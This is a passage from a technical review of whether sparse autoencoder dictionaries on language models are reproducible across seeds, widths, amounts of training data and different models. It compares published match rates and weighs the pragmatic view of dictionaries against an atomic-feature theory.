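| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

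Making the dictionary four times wider lowers the stable share in seven of the nine settings, though only slightly in some. The unstable share rises in five settings and falls in four. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it jumps from 9.6% at 32,768 latents to 46.8% at 65,536. No other setting has a similar jump, so a training problem, such as many dead latents, seems a more likely cause than width itself.

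The layer can matter as much as the width. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents in the narrower dictionaries falls from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, and the decline in Gemma is similar. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in early layers, but overlap dropped again in the last layer and changed little in between. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, a family of small open models, latents overlapped more when the SAEs were trained on MLP outputs than on the residual stream, but in Pythia they did not.

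Two SAEs of different widths disagree far more than two of the same width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared ReLU SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a nearest neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.7. When an SAE with 1,536 latents was compared with one half that size, 43% of the larger SAE's latents (657) had no close counterpart. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also reconstructed text containing the phrase noticeably worse than other text, so it was missing information, not just arranging it differently.

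### More training and more data

Longer training makes SAEs agree more, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of their main TopK setup from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%, compared with about 10% at one billion tokens. The stable share was still rising at the end, but at a slowing rate. Undertraining can explain some of the disagreement between seeds, but evidently not all of it.

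Researchers who stop training once the reconstruction looks good will stop much too early for reproducible latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They applied the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. To measure reconstruction, they used the "loss recovered", which is 1 if the model predicts as well from the reconstruction as from the real activations, and 0 if it predicts as badly as it does with the activations set to zero. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they found:

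| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Strict match at 0.7 | Loss recovered, shortfall from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 0.007 |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 0.002 |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 0.002 |

An SAE trained on a hundredth of the data falls less than 0.01 short of the reference SAE in loss recovered but shares almost none of its latents under the strict rule. Loss recovered is a lenient measure because its baseline sets the layer's activations to zero, which is very destructive, but the contrast is still striking. At 5 million tokens, two thirds of the latents already have a consistent partner, and the average decoder similarity over all matched pairs is 0.45. The latents' directions seem to become roughly established early in training and more precise later.

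The share of strict matches also rose with more training data on Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and for both ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs had a higher share in every case. On Gemma, their share rose from 28.4% at 5 million tokens to 47.3% at 50 million.

It is harder to say what these percentages imply for a change of seed. Ghosh and colleagues give no figure for two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds, so there is no ceiling to compare the 29% with. The SAEs may not even have had different seeds. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, a ReLU latent that died before it moved far would count as an excellent match, which might partly explain why ReLU SAEs matched so well after only 5 million tokens.

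The experiment may also fail to separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed across budgets, but also each activation as used only once. At 2,048 activations per step, 5 million activations would run out after about 2,400 steps, while the reference needs about 244,000. If the smaller budgets had fewer steps, the rise from 2% to 29% could come from longer training as much as from more varied data.

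### Why 30%, 42%, 75% and 94% are compatible

Taken out of context, the published shares look like a dispute about whether SAEs are reproducible. All four of these use a cut-off of 0.7, but little else is the same:

| Share with a match | Model and location | SAE type | Latents | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Llama 3 8B, MLP | TopK | About 131,000 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder |
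| 42% | Pythia-160M, MLP | TopK | 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder |
| 75% | GPT-2 small, residual stream | TopK | 16,384 | Nearest neighbour, decoder only |
| 94% | GPT-2 small, residual stream | ReLU | 768 and up | Nearest neighbour, decoder only |

The gap between 75% and 94% is the easiest to explain, because the model and the rule are the same and the layers are adjacent. SAE type alone can account for most of it. Gerasimov and colleagues counted 81% of the latents in the sparser ReLU SAE as stable and almost none as unstable. If the 19% in between reappear about 60% of the time, as such latents do for TopK, a typical second SAE would match about 91% of the dictionary. That is close to the 94% that Leask and colleagues found with different SAEs and training text.

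Paulo and Belrose suggested that the earlier figures were higher because those SAEs had smaller dictionaries and were of a different type. Size is the weaker explanation, because the ReLU SAEs that Braun and colleagues found to be similar across seeds were not much smaller than the SAEs that shared only 42% of their latents. The ReLU SAEs started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still alive in the one that Braun and colleagues analysed most closely.

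The 30% and 42% figures use the same matching rule and the same type of SAE, but the 30% figure comes from Llama 3 8B, a much larger model whose SAEs have four times as many latents. Paulo and Belrose found lower overlap both for wider SAEs and for larger models, and these two figures alone can't show how much of the difference is due to each.

The gap between 42% and 75% is the most puzzling. Both figures come from TopK SAEs on small models with 768-dimensional residual streams. The SAEs with the lower figure were trained on eight times as many tokens, which should have raised it. Differences in model and width don't seem to explain the gap either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 53% to 57% of the latents were stable, depending on the layer. Those stable latents alone would put the average share of recurring latents at 50% or more.

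The gap could still come from the location in the model, the value of k, the training text or the matching rule. The pairing method made almost no difference in either study, but requiring the encoder directions to match as well might. The cut-off matters under the strict rule. When Ghosh and colleagues compared the 50-million-token BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B with its reference, 73% of latents matched at a cut-off of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Applying the strict rule to the 96 GPT-2 SAEs would show how much of the gap comes from the encoder requirement, without any new training.

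## Why autoencoders trained on one model disagree

Two SAEs trained on the same model, text and loss function can end up different for only a few reasons, and a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues amounts to a list of them. They proved that two dictionaries approach the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, as the amount of data grows, provided that:

- both runs minimise the same loss on the same kind of data;
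- the average loss on the sample approaches the true average loss, for every possible setting of the weights;
- training comes close to the lowest loss that the sample allows;
- all the solutions with the lowest true loss have the same directions.

The theorem compares an SAE trained on part of the data with one trained on all of it, but the same reasoning applies to two SAEs trained with different seeds. These SAEs meet the theorem's first condition by design, so any lasting disagreement between them must come from too little data, training that settles on a poor solution, or a loss with several equally good solutions.

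### Data, local optima and absorption

Too little data is a weak explanation for the disagreement on its own. In the seed comparisons by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, every run saw the same activations in the same order, so any quirks in the sample affected all runs alike, and some latents stayed unstable even after 10 billion tokens.

Paulo and Belrose point to the many local optima of the loss (points where no small change to the weights lowers it). The random starting weights determine which optimum a run reaches. This explains why runs can differ, but not how much. They remark that one might have expected the optima to share more latents.

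If runs get stuck, a better starting point should help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations essentially as well as a standard SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one that started from random weights and trained on the same number of tokens. A more reproducible dictionary therefore exists with no apparent loss in reconstruction quality, though finding it required training several SAEs.

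However, the tuning also moved some latents back towards directions that few other runs share. Getting stuck can't explain this, because these latents started out reproducible and minimizing the loss moved them away. The tuning also lasted only two million tokens, and longer training might undo more of the gain.

Absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role. Benchmark results that Paulo and Belrose cite show it getting worse with fewer active latents, longer training and wider dictionaries. If absorption caused most of the disagreement, SAEs should agree more when more latents are active, and less when they are trained longer or have wider dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs did agree less, but agreement fell with more active latents and rose with longer training. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the test they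 used was designed mainly for the residual stream and may miss it in MLP outputs. They offer no comparable test for splitting.

### A shared region with many possible bases

That leaves the possibility that the loss has several equally good solutions. If a group of features occupies a small subspace, an SAE can represent the points in it with many different sets of directions, just as a map can give positions by north and east or by northeast and southeast. If one SAE has r perpendicular directions in the subspace, another can have a direction there whose cosine with each of them is only 1/√r, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.58 in three and 0.32 in ten. So in three or more dimensions, two dictionaries can cover the same subspace and still fail to match at a cut-off of 0.7.

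Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the seed dependence in real SAEs is of this kind. In their 96 SAEs for GPT-2, they measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy using the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one. The effective rank equals n when directions are spread evenly over n dimensions. For equal numbers of latents, it was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones, out of a possible 768.

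The unstable latents also occupy much the same region in every run. A linear classifier trained to recognise them by their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well in another, with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for nearly as much of a second run's unstable latents as the second run's own main directions did.

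Still, a region of 500 dimensions out of 768 is not small. It might consist of many small subspaces, each with its own ambiguity, but the effective rank of all the unstable latents together can't show whether it does.

To find out whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The feature directions are the rows of

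W = D stacked on UV

where D is an 80 × 32 matrix of unrestricted directions, U is 20 × 2 and V is 2 × 32. The last 20 features therefore all lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight randomly chosen rows, all with a weight of 1. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on these sums. The SAEs learned the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 confined features had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, and they matched the true directions poorly.

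A data point contains 1.6 of the confined features on average. Their sum is a single point in the plane, and three well-spread latents can represent any point there with at most two active at a time. The SAE can therefore reconstruct the data without finding the 20 true directions.

A simple choice of basis does not fully explain the disagreement. Four directions at right angles come within 45 degrees of every direction in a plane, so 20 latents spread around the plane would nearly always have a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Unless the test used a stricter cut-off, many of the learned latents must point partly out of the plane. Perhaps a few latents cover the plane and the others become mixtures with ordinary features. The subspaces that different runs learned for the confined features overlapped more than random ones would, but the ambiguity seems messier than a rotation within a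 shared plane.

The data still contained enough information to find the true directions. Gerasimov and colleagues selected points on which exactly one unstable latent was active and computed

x − x̂ + zⱼdⱼ

This removes the other latents' contributions and leaves approximately the one confined feature that was present. The results formed clusters, and replacing the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres brought them much closer to the true directions. The method requires knowing the number of confined features in advance. It also did not improve reconstruction, even after the encoder was retrained, so the more accurate directions could not have been chosen by their reconstruction score.

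### What happens when the unstable latents are removed

Disagreement between autoencoders matters less if the latents they disagree on contribute little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed N randomly chosen stable latents from an SAE's reconstruction and, separately, 4N unstable ones. The factor of four roughly compensates for unstable latents being less active. They repeated the draw ten times for each N. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance, but removing far fewer stable ones reduced it considerably. When they fed the reconstructions back into GPT-2, its predictions showed the same contrast.

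These latents may be unstable partly because they contribute little. Squared error gives low weight to directions in which activations vary little, so training only weakly constrains the latents there. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a loss that gives these directions more weight. It reduced the number of unstable latents but made the reconstruction substantially worse.

They caution that the results depend on the cut-offs, and that the shared-subspace account describes one mechanism and may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. The removal test also averages over ordinary web text, so a latent for court citations, for example, would barely change the average even if it mattered a great deal in legal documents.

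### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Shared subspaces would arise if some concepts need several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined concepts with a continuous range of values in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 19, the activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly. They call these shapes manifolds and model an activation as the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds.

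An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that span the subspace containing it, so that their activations serve as coordinates. It can also tile the manifold with latents that each respond to one stretch. Either way, different SAEs can learn different latents, because many sets of directions span the same subspace and the borders between tiles can fall anywhere. For example, one SAE might have a latent for Friday and Saturday where another has one for Saturday and Sunday.

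Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found that all of them needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold had dimensions. For the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so became active once a decade, and others that indicated the decade. The researchers call this mixture of overlapping and redundant latents "dilution". In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents per point, and dilution set in as that number rose. Redundant latents give an SAE more ways to reconstruct the same point, which could help explain why TopK SAEs agree less across seeds when more latents are active.

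Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain why dictionaries are unstable, but their main experiments compare types of SAE rather than SAEs trained from different seeds. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the unstable latents found in GPT-2. The manifolds in the study represent meanings such as dates, temperatures and colours, whereas a typical unstable latent in GPT-2 responds to words that begin with "Tor". A direct test would check whether the latents that tile the years in one SAE are especially likely to be missing from an SAE trained from a second seed.

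Such a test would have to compare groups of latents. Latents that each cover part of the same manifold need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the known groups from decoder similarity, but measures based on which latents are active together worked much better.

### A dictionary as one useful decomposition among several

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. In their view, finding features means looking for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which can be divided further. Leask and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones), and their experiments test completeness and atomicity.

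One test of completeness used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and involved inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it was called novel. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which was now counted twice. Decoder similarity predicted the outcome fairly well, and latents whose best match in the smaller SAE had a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Adding all of these from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768 reduced the squared error by almost 10%, which shows that small dictionaries are incomplete.

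On Gemma 2 2B, the similarity threshold separating duplicate latents from new ones was 0.4. A latent can therefore duplicate what another SAE already represents, even if the pair falls below the 0.7 cut-off for counting recurring latents.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of the 49,152 directions with about four of its 2,304 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

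The number of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can affect which features it learns. Suppose an SAE is trained on objects that come in three colours and three shapes. If it learns six latents, one for each colour and each shape, two are active for each object. If it learns nine, one for each combination, only one is active. An SAE with room for nine latents can therefore lower its sparsity penalty by learning "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

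The evidence against atomic latents is suggestive but not conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and being able to split a direction into parts does not prove that GPT-2 processes Einstein as a combination of those parts. The experiments also provide little evidence about uniqueness, since 94% of latents matched between SAEs of the same size. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

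### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view: models do have a definite set of basic features, and SAEs find more of them as they grow. They start from a postulate. For every input x, the model's representation is

f(x) = A z(x)

where A has M columns of length one, the atomic directions, and z(x) gives the activations of the M atoms. The activations are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. There must also be a positive constant γ such that

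‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

This condition rules out two different sets of K activations that produce the same vector, so f(x) determines z(x).

The uniqueness theorem adds an assumption about the inputs, which the paper calls richness. Every set of K atoms must occur together, in proportions so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting activations. Now take any other dictionary that also describes every f(x) exactly, satisfies the same kind of condition, and has m latents with at most k active. Peng and colleagues proved that:

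- k is never below K;
- if m is below M, then k is at least 2K;
- if m = M and k = K, the dictionary is identical to the atomic one, apart from the order of its latents.

Earlier uniqueness results, including the one that Song and colleagues relied on, compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. The new theorem also rules out smaller and sparser alternatives, but it does not rule out dictionaries with more than M latents if at least K of them can be active at once.

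In the coloured-shapes example, suppose every object has one colour and one shape in fixed proportions. Two colours then never occur together, so the data are not rich for the six-latent dictionary. They are rich for the nine-latent one, with K = 1, and by the theorem's standard "blue square" is an atom and "blue" is not. Which features count as atomic therefore depends on which combinations the inputs contain, not only on what people would consider basic.

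Real SAEs are probably much smaller than M and reconstruct activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues proved what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most prevalent. A dictionary of m latents recovers atom i, in both its direction and its activations, if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

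for a constant C that does not depend on m or M. The proof assumes that the SAE uses the correct K and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Exactly K atoms must be active on every input, no atom may always accompany another, and activation strengths must vary over their whole range.

The guarantee is weak. If prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary size m, so making the dictionary 32 times larger raises that number less than sixfold. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee requires.

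Another version of the principle allows hierarchies, in which a parent feature such as "music" is active whenever a child such as "jazz" is. It guarantees latents with the right activation patterns but not the right directions, because for any λ ≥ 0

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

Here i is the parent and j the child. Both sides use the same number of latents, active on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs, as in absorption. So even if atoms exist, latents from two SAEs can be active on the same inputs and still not match by decoder direction.

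### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings. These SAEs reconstruct one vector per text, whereas those discussed so far mostly reconstruct the activations behind each token.

The first prediction was that many latents of a small SAE would persist in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match at 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More prevalent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory implies.

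They also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts would share latents. They compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on the full collection, on its Wikipedia-based datasets, on the datasets without Wikipedia, and on two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, at most 15% of directions matched, and usually about 1%. This shows that similar data alone do not make any two sets of directions match. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because when several components have nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely. Comparing SAEs trained on the same texts with different seeds would better measure how much of the mismatch comes from the data.

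The third prediction was that sufficiently large SAEs would have latents for both parent and child features. Peng and colleagues looked for single latents that identified word prefixes, places and groups of organisms. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents did best at every level of these hierarchies. Some parent features disappeared at medium sizes and then returned. The table gives the share of words with each longer prefix on which the Gemini SAEs' latent for words starting with "a" was active.

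| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium SAE, separate latents covered "ab", "ap" and "as", and each latent's direction combined a general "a" component with one specific to its prefix. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures "molecules" and expect them to break up into "atoms" as SAEs grow. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so this kind of splitting may result mostly from allowing too few active latents.

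These comparisons were each made within one embedding model, so they can't show that separately trained models have the same atoms. Peng and colleagues also compared the largest Gemini SAE with the largest Nemotron SAE. About 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, matched at an activation correlation of 0.7.

### Where the two views differ

Some of the evidence that seems to divide the two views fits both. Leask and colleagues measured how many latents of a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues measured how many latents of a smaller SAE persisted in larger ones. If a dictionary doubled in size and kept all its old latents, half of its latents would be new. Leask and colleagues found that 43% were new when they went from 768 latents to 1,536, and the recovery principle predicts such new latents. Some splitting must also have occurred, because the other 879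 latents can't all have had separate counterparts among the smaller SAE's 768.

Paulo and Belrose found that a smaller share of latents matched in wider dictionaries. This also fits both views, because the recovery principle concerns the number of matches rather than the share. In layer 7 of GPT-2, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents slightly lowered the stable share but raised the number of stable latents from about 7,300 to 28,300.

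The atomic theory better explains which latents recur. It predicts that common features will be the most reproducible, and they are. The pragmatic view is compatible with this pattern but gives no reason to expect it. However, it more easily accommodates the influence of the training objective. For example, Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only to preserve a model's predictions learned quite different latents from one seed to the next.

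The atomic theory has more trouble explaining how the number of active latents affects reproducibility. Peng and colleagues attribute mixed latents to allowing too few active latents, so dictionaries should become more reproducible as that number, K, approaches its correct value. In the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the stable share was highest at 32 active latents per token, the lowest number they tried. This fits the theory if the correct K for that layer is 32 or less, but then those SAEs had too many active latents, not too few.

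The postulate conflicts most sharply with the idea that features share subspaces. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so for K of 2 or more, the postulate forbids three atoms in one plane. Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic data have 20 features in a plane, which violates this rule. If real models contain such groups, the postulate is false for those features, although it might hold approximately for the rest. Peng and colleagues reply to the work on manifolds that atoms with unrelated directions can trace a curved shape if their activations are correlated. They show small sets of latents that reproduce the shapes for dates and colours.

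The kind of test that Peng and colleagues ran could not easily refute the atomic theory. The recovery principle sets a lower limit on the number of shared latents, but the constant C is unknown, so a result of 30% would have been about as consistent with the theory as 70%. A better test would follow the unstable latents of a small SAE into much larger ones. If they are rare atoms and the small dictionary has room for only some of them, they should become stable once there is room for all. If they are arbitrary directions in a shared subspace, they should stay unstable at any width. The existing data are mixed. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents was much smaller in the wider dictionaries at layer 4 but slightly larger at layer 10. These figures cover whole dictionaries, so they don't show what happened to the latents that were unstable in the smaller one.

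## Matching latents between different language models

Peng and colleagues matched 8% of latents between the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries. They compared activations because decoder directions from two models don't share a space and often don't have the same number of entries. For example, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined.

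Researchers run both models on the same text and correlate their latents' activations. The activations have to line up token by token, so most of these studies choose models that share a tokenizer. Some studies that train dictionaries jointly instead align the tokens from different tokenizers, much as Dravid and colleagues did for neurons.

### From two seeds to two architectures

Researchers at Anthropic made an early comparison in 2023, using two one-layer transformers that differed only in random seed. Each had 512 MLP neurons, and the researchers trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each. For every latent in the first SAE, they found the highest activation correlation with any latent in the second. The median of these correlations was 0.72. The same search among the neurons gave a median of 0.46, although part of the difference between the medians may arise because each latent had eight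 times as many candidate matches as each neuron.

They also asked whether latents that activate together have the same effect on the model's output. In a one-layer model, a latent's direct effect on each word of the vocabulary is easy to compute, and matched latents were much less similar in these effects than in their activations. A latent for Arabic script and its counterpart had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their vocabulary effects correlated at only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two latents both responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their vocabulary effects correlated negatively. Both still strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and their effects differed only on words that were implausible there anyway. When the researchers weighted each activation by the latent's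 effect on the token that followed, the correlations between these weighted activations agreed closely with the original activation correlations. Activation correlation therefore seemed a reasonable stand-in for function, at least in a one-layer model.

A low correlation could still come from either the language models or the SAEs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, came closer to separating these causes by running three comparisons with the same method. They mainly compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both models have 768 dimensions, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. They trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of both models, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran a million tokens of web text through the models and found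 each Pythia latent's highest Pearson correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba. The second comparison replaced Mamba with a Pythia trained from another seed, and the third compared two sets of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

| What differs between the two sets of SAEs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE training only | 0.81 |
| SAE training and model seed | 0.76 |
| SAE training and architecture | 0.74 |

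The average score between a transformer and a Mamba model is 0.26 short of perfect, but two SAEs on the same transformer already fall 0.19 short. Changing the model's seed adds 0.05 to the shortfall, and switching to Mamba adds another 0.02. Most of the apparent mismatch between a transformer and a Mamba model would therefore also appear between two SAEs on one transformer.

The last step is probably a little too small, because Mamba has twice as many layers. Each Pythia latent had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and 295,000 in the other Pythia, and extra candidates can raise the best correlation but not lower it. The difference also varied between latents. For over 60% of Pythia's latents, the best correlation was about the same in Mamba as in the second Pythia, and for 90% the difference was between −0.22 and +0.14. More than 30% had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

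When Wang and colleagues inspected the matched pairs, they found that those with correlations close to 1 typically responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. Latents for more complex themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Latents with correlations below about 0.2 mostly made no sense to a human reader. GPT-4o's ratings of each latent's complexity, based on the ten samples that activated it most, showed the same trend.

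The trend was weaker between two SAEs on the same model, which suggests that the lower scores of complex latents come partly from differences between the language models. Any model can identify commas exactly, but models may differ in how strongly they represent a passage as an example of an abstract theme.

Matched latents were also at similar relative depths. For example, layer 5 of Pythia tended to match layers around 10 in Mamba. The two architectures shared at least one algorithm, which completes repeated sequences (having seen "A B", the model predicts B after the next A) by combining information about neighbouring tokens and looking it up later. Pythia-style models do this with a pair of attention heads. Mamba has no attention heads and instead uses a short convolution that writes the information into its running state one token late.

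MLP neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity to their nearest equivalents in Mamba. Comparing only neurons would have suggested that the two models had almost nothing in common.

### The rate to compare with

The match rate between two language models can be well below 100% even if their features are identical, because SAEs trained on the same model don't all find the same features. Suppose a model has 15,000 features, and every SAE finds the same 5,000 of them and has an even chance of finding each of the other 10,000. Each SAE then has about 10,000 latents. A second SAE trained on the same model will find the 5,000 reliable features and about half of the first SAE's other 5,000, so about 75% of the latents will match. The match rate would be the same for an SAE trained on a different model with exactly the same features.

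| Where the second SAE comes from | Match rate | Match rate divided by 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 75% | 100% |
| A model with all the same features | 75% | 100% |
| A model that lacks a fifth of each group | 60% | 80% |
| A model that lacks 3,000 of the less reliable features | 67.5% | 90% |

In the third row, dividing the match rate by the rate within one model correctly shows that 20% of the features are missing. Without this correction, the estimate would be 40%. The correction is less accurate in the last row, where the model also lacks 20% of the features, but ones that SAEs often miss anyway. Their absence lowers the match rate less, so the corrected figure overstates how many features the models share.

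The within-model rate is a fair ceiling only if the SAE type, width, training and matching rule are all the same. Width alone can change the rate greatly. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with a new seed and matched the decoder directions one to one. The share that matched was 91.8% with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, though the last SAE also had twice as many active latents per input. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes SAEs with 15 latents, trained on sentences from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across five seeds, 93.3% of those latents matched.

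The 8% match rate for Gemini and Nemotron came from SAEs with 131,072 latents, wider than any of these. Nobody has reported the within-model rate at that width, but if the trend continues, it is below 55%. Even compared with 50%, 8% is low, so the two embedding models probably differ, or at least their SAEs differ more than two SAEs trained on one model would. The comparison is rough because the 8% comes from comparing activations and the 54.5% from comparing directions.

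A cross-model rate above the within-model rate is a sign that something is wrong with the comparison. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied how latents change when a model is pruned, meaning that some of its weights are set to zero. A pruned model keeps the original's coordinates, so decoder directions are still comparable. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their latents, counting mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7, while the original and a lightly pruned version typically shared 50% to 80%.

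Borobia and colleagues take the gap as evidence that their measurements reflect pruning rather than random variation between SAEs. The gap could also arise if the SAEs on the two models started from the same random weights. The comparisons between models use seed 0 as the reference, and the SAEs trained on only 1.5 million tokens, so many latents may have stayed close to their initial values. Those latents would then match between the two models regardless of what the models had learned.

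One of the paper's results also suggests this. After mild pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents survived but only 14.6% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features depend on more specialised weights, which pruning is less likely to damage. But rare latents also receive the least training, so they move least from their starting point. In studies that do change the SAE's seed, common latents recur more often than rare ones. Repeating the comparison with a fresh SAE seed for each pruned model would show which explanation is right.

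Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the SAE seed and the model seed separately. No 2026 study appears to have repeated this design. Using it on the PolyPythias models could give a match rate with a cut-off for each type of seed change, which would be easier to interpret than an average correlation.

### The geometry of paired latents

Lan and colleagues asked whether the latents in two models' dictionaries might be arranged in similar ways even if the latents themselves differ. For example, the latents for "king" and "queen" might be as close together in one dictionary as in the other. They call this analogous feature universality. To test it, they first pair latents by activation and then compare the arrangement of the pairs' decoder directions.

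They used SAEs that other groups had already trained, on these pairs of models:

- Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M
- Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B
- Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B
- Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B
- two Gemma models and their own instruction-tuned versions

For each latent in one SAE, Lan and colleagues find the latent in the other with the highest activation correlation. They discard many of these pairs. They drop a pair if either latent has a newline, a space, padding or common punctuation among its top five activating tokens, because such latents seemed to produce bad matches. The two latents must also share at least one top-five token and have a correlation of at least 0.1. Finally, they remove cases in which several latents were matched to the same one, so only one-to-one pairs remain.

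They build two matrices from the n remaining pairs. Row i of X is the decoder direction of the first latent in pair i, and row i of Y is the decoder direction of its partner. X and Y have the same number of rows but can have different numbers of columns, since the models may differ in width. Two standard methods can compare these matrices even though the models' coordinates are unrelated.

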